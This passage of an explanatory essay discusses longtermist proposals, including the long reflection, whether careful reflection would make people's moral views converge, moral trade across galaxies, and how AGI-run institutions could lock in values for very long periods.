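Some of his critics on the forum reply that humans lived in nearly static societies for most of their history and could do so again. Others grant that an endless reflection would be grim but think the likely alternatives are worse. These include extinction and economic competition among digital minds that gradually drives out human values. They could be right about the alternatives, but this supports the long reflection as a way to avoid disaster, and it may still be a poor way to find the best future.

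A pause might even make people worse at reflecting. In war, trade and engineering, some kinds of bad thinking lead to defeat, bankruptcy or collapsed bridges. Without such consequences, ideas could spread because they are fun to believe or make the believer look virtuous. And in a society without growth, people can gain only at each other's expense, so they may use moral arguments mainly to claim a bigger share. This objection has some merit, but competition can also reward immoral practices, as it did the slave trade for centuries. The objection also applies mainly to a strict version of the pause, and Ord expects progress in most areas to continue.

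Stocker doubts that philosophers do their best work in isolation from the pressures of their time. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the philosophers of the long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on. There may also be no single answer. Following Isaiah Berlin, Stocker suggests that some good things exclude others, as the political freedom of Athens excluded the discipline of Sparta. MacAskill allows for this, saying that different parts of civilisation could pursue different values if some questions prove impossible to settle.

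Others object to philosophers making such plans at all. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) complains that MacAskill and the movement around him have made themselves humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. It adds that conquerors brought about most of MacAskill's own examples of lasting lock-in, and that this should put people off the project. MacAskill could answer that the long reflection is meant to prevent lock-in, but somebody would still have to enforce it on people who had not agreed to wait.

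MacAskill has since loosened the proposal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he calls the long reflection one version of a "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future whose members don't yet know what that future is. He provisionally suggests that such a society needs, among other things, to keep a wide variety of futures possible and to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures. These two aims conflict if a later generation decides, after reflection, that the structures are the problem.

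### Would careful people agree?

In 2018 MacAskill hoped that if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with enough time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would be more inclined to suspect there was none. He and Fin Moorhouse examine this hope in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) and end up doubtful.

They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible, and compare reaching one to sailing to a small, distant island. They then ask whether people would steer towards it under reasonably good conditions, meaning that nothing such as an early lock-in has already put it out of reach. This would require what they call WAM-convergence, which is

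- widespread, in that most people with power share in it;
- accurate, in that the view they converge on is correct, or close enough;
- motivational, in that the view significantly affects what they do.

The motive has to be a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Alice may want to help the poor and believe that this is best. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, she lacks the required motive.

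People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is weak evidence of where reflection would lead, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a hospital. With far more power over the world, the first might want to create undifferentiated bliss, and the second would see little point in it. People also conform to avoid the consequences of dissent. The president of the Mormon Church received a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

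They compare people reflecting on their values to walkers setting out from the same spot. Two walkers will still be near each other after ten metres, whatever directions they take, but this does not show that they will be close after a hundred miles. If their paths differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, people today may agree only because none of them has reflected for long.

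Past moral progress does not reassure them either. As with the random walk, history would seem to have moved towards our values whatever path it had taken. The spread of liberal values might be an accident of who industrialised first and who won the major wars. It might depend on an economy that needs educated workers, and end once machines do the work. Or countries may have conformed for the sake of peace and trade. Values have also got worse by some standards. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. Many victims of past injustice helped to end it by protesting and organising, but farm animals cannot do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

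#### If there are moral facts, and if there are not

MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but they expect most people to find the truth weird, even alien. People might then learn what is right and not care, if someone can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it. Philosophers in the 2020 survey were divided on whether that is possible. If moral beliefs always motivate, people could avoid learning uncomfortable truths, as someone who suspects she should give more to charity may avoid a lecture about it.

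If there are no moral facts, and what is right for each person depends on how she would idealise her own values, the gap between morality and motivation shrinks, but people have less reason to reach the same moral conclusions. The facts and the demand for consistency leave many ethical questions open. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want the greatest total happiness, would need to agree on which experiences are happiest and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They could also choose different ways of reflecting, as the discussion of idealisation showed.

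Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 such questions and that two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. The probability that they agree on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the chance on each question is 50%, the probability that they agree on all 20 is about one in a million.

#### The case for convergence

The walkers drift apart because nothing guides them, but people who reflect can study the same evidence and correct each other's errors. Mathematicians who start from different places don't usually prove contradictory theorems. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that much moral disagreement comes from disputes about facts, or from mistakes that people would recognise if someone pointed them out. AI advisers could remove much of both. They could also let everyone run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. Bostrom has compared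 our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it. If he is right, philosophers' failure to agree so far is poor evidence about what better minds would conclude.

If moral realism is true, something may also pull different agents' values together, as in the model of drift and pull. One moral view might have much better arguments than the others. Or the value of an experience might be part of how it feels, so that anyone who has a good experience tends to see that it is good. Humans, aliens and AIs could then reach the same conclusions from very different starting points.

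The motivation to do good could come with wealth and time. Once people are millions of times richer, they may run out of things to want for themselves, so even a weak desire to do good would direct most of their spending. Altruists who care about the distant future also save more, and might eventually own most of the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering what is valuable and bringing it about.

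An anti-realist doesn't have to be pessimistic either. *Viatopia and Buy-In* argues that most people are satisficers, who are content once they have enough of what they want. They could be happy with the same future without settling every question about the nature of happiness. In the calculation above, they would need to agree on perhaps three of the 20 questions. With a 90% chance of agreement on each, the chance of agreeing on all three is 73%.

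MacAskill and Moorhouse answer much of this. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose their AIs in the same way. Patient savers may be saving to serve a mistaken ideology. Billionaires together own around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield. This suggests that wealth alone does not make people generous, though few of these billionaires can have spent long working out what they would want on reflection.

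Much of the disagreement depends on how closely people have to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to create something near the best possible world. Successive generations could fail at that and still all condemn slavery, so their pessimism does not extend to every moral conclusion a generation might hope to pass on. Still, what people agree on today may not survive later reflection.

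#### What the estimate measures

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments in the essay raised his estimate to close to 10%, and deeper analysis then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

This is the average share of achievable value that humanity would realize if it survives, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. It is not the probability of convergence or of a great future. An average of 7% could come from a 7% chance of the best possible future and a 93% chance of a worthless one, or from the certainty of a future with 7% of the possible value, which might still be far better than the present.

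MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless recommend acting mostly as if broad convergence is possible. If it isn't, the obvious way to promote your own values is to seek power, but someone with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold still has only a ten-millionth. If broad convergence is possible, the future is worth much more in expectation, and small improvements to everyone's prospects achieve more. This is a reason to bet on convergence, but it doesn't make convergence more likely.

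### Trading instead of agreeing

MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in trade between people who still disagree. A collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can get most of them without being especially rich, because the owners would rather have his money. People can trade for moral reasons too. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

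The gains could be enormous in a future with whole galaxies to share. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups might also share resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, a society of people who are both blissful and wise could satisfy both groups better than dividing the territory would.

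Trade works less well between two groups that always want more of everything, since neither has anything it is happy to give up. It can also fail between people with very similar views. Two worshippers who agree that worship is supremely important but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether he gives in or refuses, he may think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If suffering weighs much more heavily than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could cancel out most of the good in the future, just as a small chance of hell outweighed a large chance of heaven in Cederborg's objection to Yudkowsky's lottery. MacAskill and Moorhouse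 say they have not studied threats in depth. They say little has been published because learning about threats can make them more likely. They also doubt whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

#### Successors who did not sign

A bargain can survive a complete loss of sympathy between the parties, provided that each would rather keep its side than see the deal collapse. If reflection often leads to reversals, this is a valuable advantage over a consensus, which lasts only as long as each new generation finds the reasons for it convincing.

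But people's wants change, and so does their power to get what they want. Suppose one group took the Milky Way because it didn't value distant galaxies. Three centuries later, its descendants have become total utilitarians and realize that their ancestors gave away almost everything they now value. By Madison's reasoning, they owe something for what they inherited, including the Milky Way. They can reply that they would never have agreed to the trade. If they had merely stopped believing in a consensus, they could persuade others or act on their own views, but here another group has a claim against them and a strong reason to enforce it.

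An early bargain is easier to reach, but it may be especially likely to disappoint the people who later have to live with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people today might settle for things they would soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they will mostly want more of whatever they never tire of, and will be much harder to satisfy.

MacAskill once suggested dividing the universe equally among the ten billion people alive and letting them trade. He estimated that each person might get a thousand galaxies. People born after the division would own only what others chose to give them. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the final allocation of star systems would depend heavily on the first, even if people later sold some or gave them away, so trade would not erase the first owners' advantage.

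Whether the disappointed could break the bargain depends on how it is enforced. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible. Such a contract would hold without the consent of successors who hadn't signed it, which would make the bargain a form of lock-in.

### Lock-in by machine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values. Institutions run by AGI could then pursue those values competently for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

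Copying values accurately is the easy part of preserving them. Suppose an institution stores five copies of its values, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. If it compares the copies every year and corrects them by majority vote, an error can survive only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that in any year is about one in 100,000, and more copies would lower it further.

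Legal entrenchment has never worked this well, partly because later judges decide what the words mean. AI systems could instead apply the rules as the founders would have, an arrangement Jefferson would probably have strongly disliked. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary by MacAskill, compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and treating their opinion of the American constitution as decisive.

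MacAskill also points out that death has always limited how long any set of values could stay dominant. In Ireland, new voters accounted for most of the shift against the abortion clause. If nobody died, reversals would have to come almost entirely from people changing their minds. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists immortality among the developments that could lock in the course of history, along with a global concentration of power, space settlement, and people's ability to modify themselves in lasting ways.

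*What is lock in* cites a definition under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Riedel's narrower definition requires a single AGI with stable values at the top of the world order. Neither definition depends on whether the values are good, so a permanent ban on slavery would count as lock-in, just as permanent slavery would.

Error correction protects data, but a mind's values may not be stored separately in a form that can be copied. If they are bound up with everything else it knows, they may change as it learns. An AI that enforces a constitution for a million years will meet cases its founders never imagined. It may apply their values badly if it learns nothing new, but further learning could lead it to conclusions that would have horrified them. Like the nobleman's wife, its designers would have to decide which changes count as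 a better understanding of the founders' values and which count as corruption.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter also asked whether values would persist if several lasting AI institutions held conflicting ones. The institutions might fight until one prevailed, or agree on a compromise and enforce it together, which could be just as hard for later people to change.

Timing is a more immediate problem for the long reflection. In the same newsletter, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion, a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, starting within ten years at over one in three. The means to lock in values could then arrive centuries before the reflection was finished. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests gaining time by delaying the widespread settlement of space and restricting the seizure of resources there.

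*The Long (Self-)Correction* asks for an earlier delay, before anyone builds powerful AI. It argues that humans are not ready because they have no workable moral theory and are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy. Fixing these flaws would take a long process that might fail, and the essay rejects the idea that well-behaved AIs could do the thinking for us. One flaw it lists is that people don't realise how incompetent they are at this kind of thinking, so they might well declare the process finished too soon.
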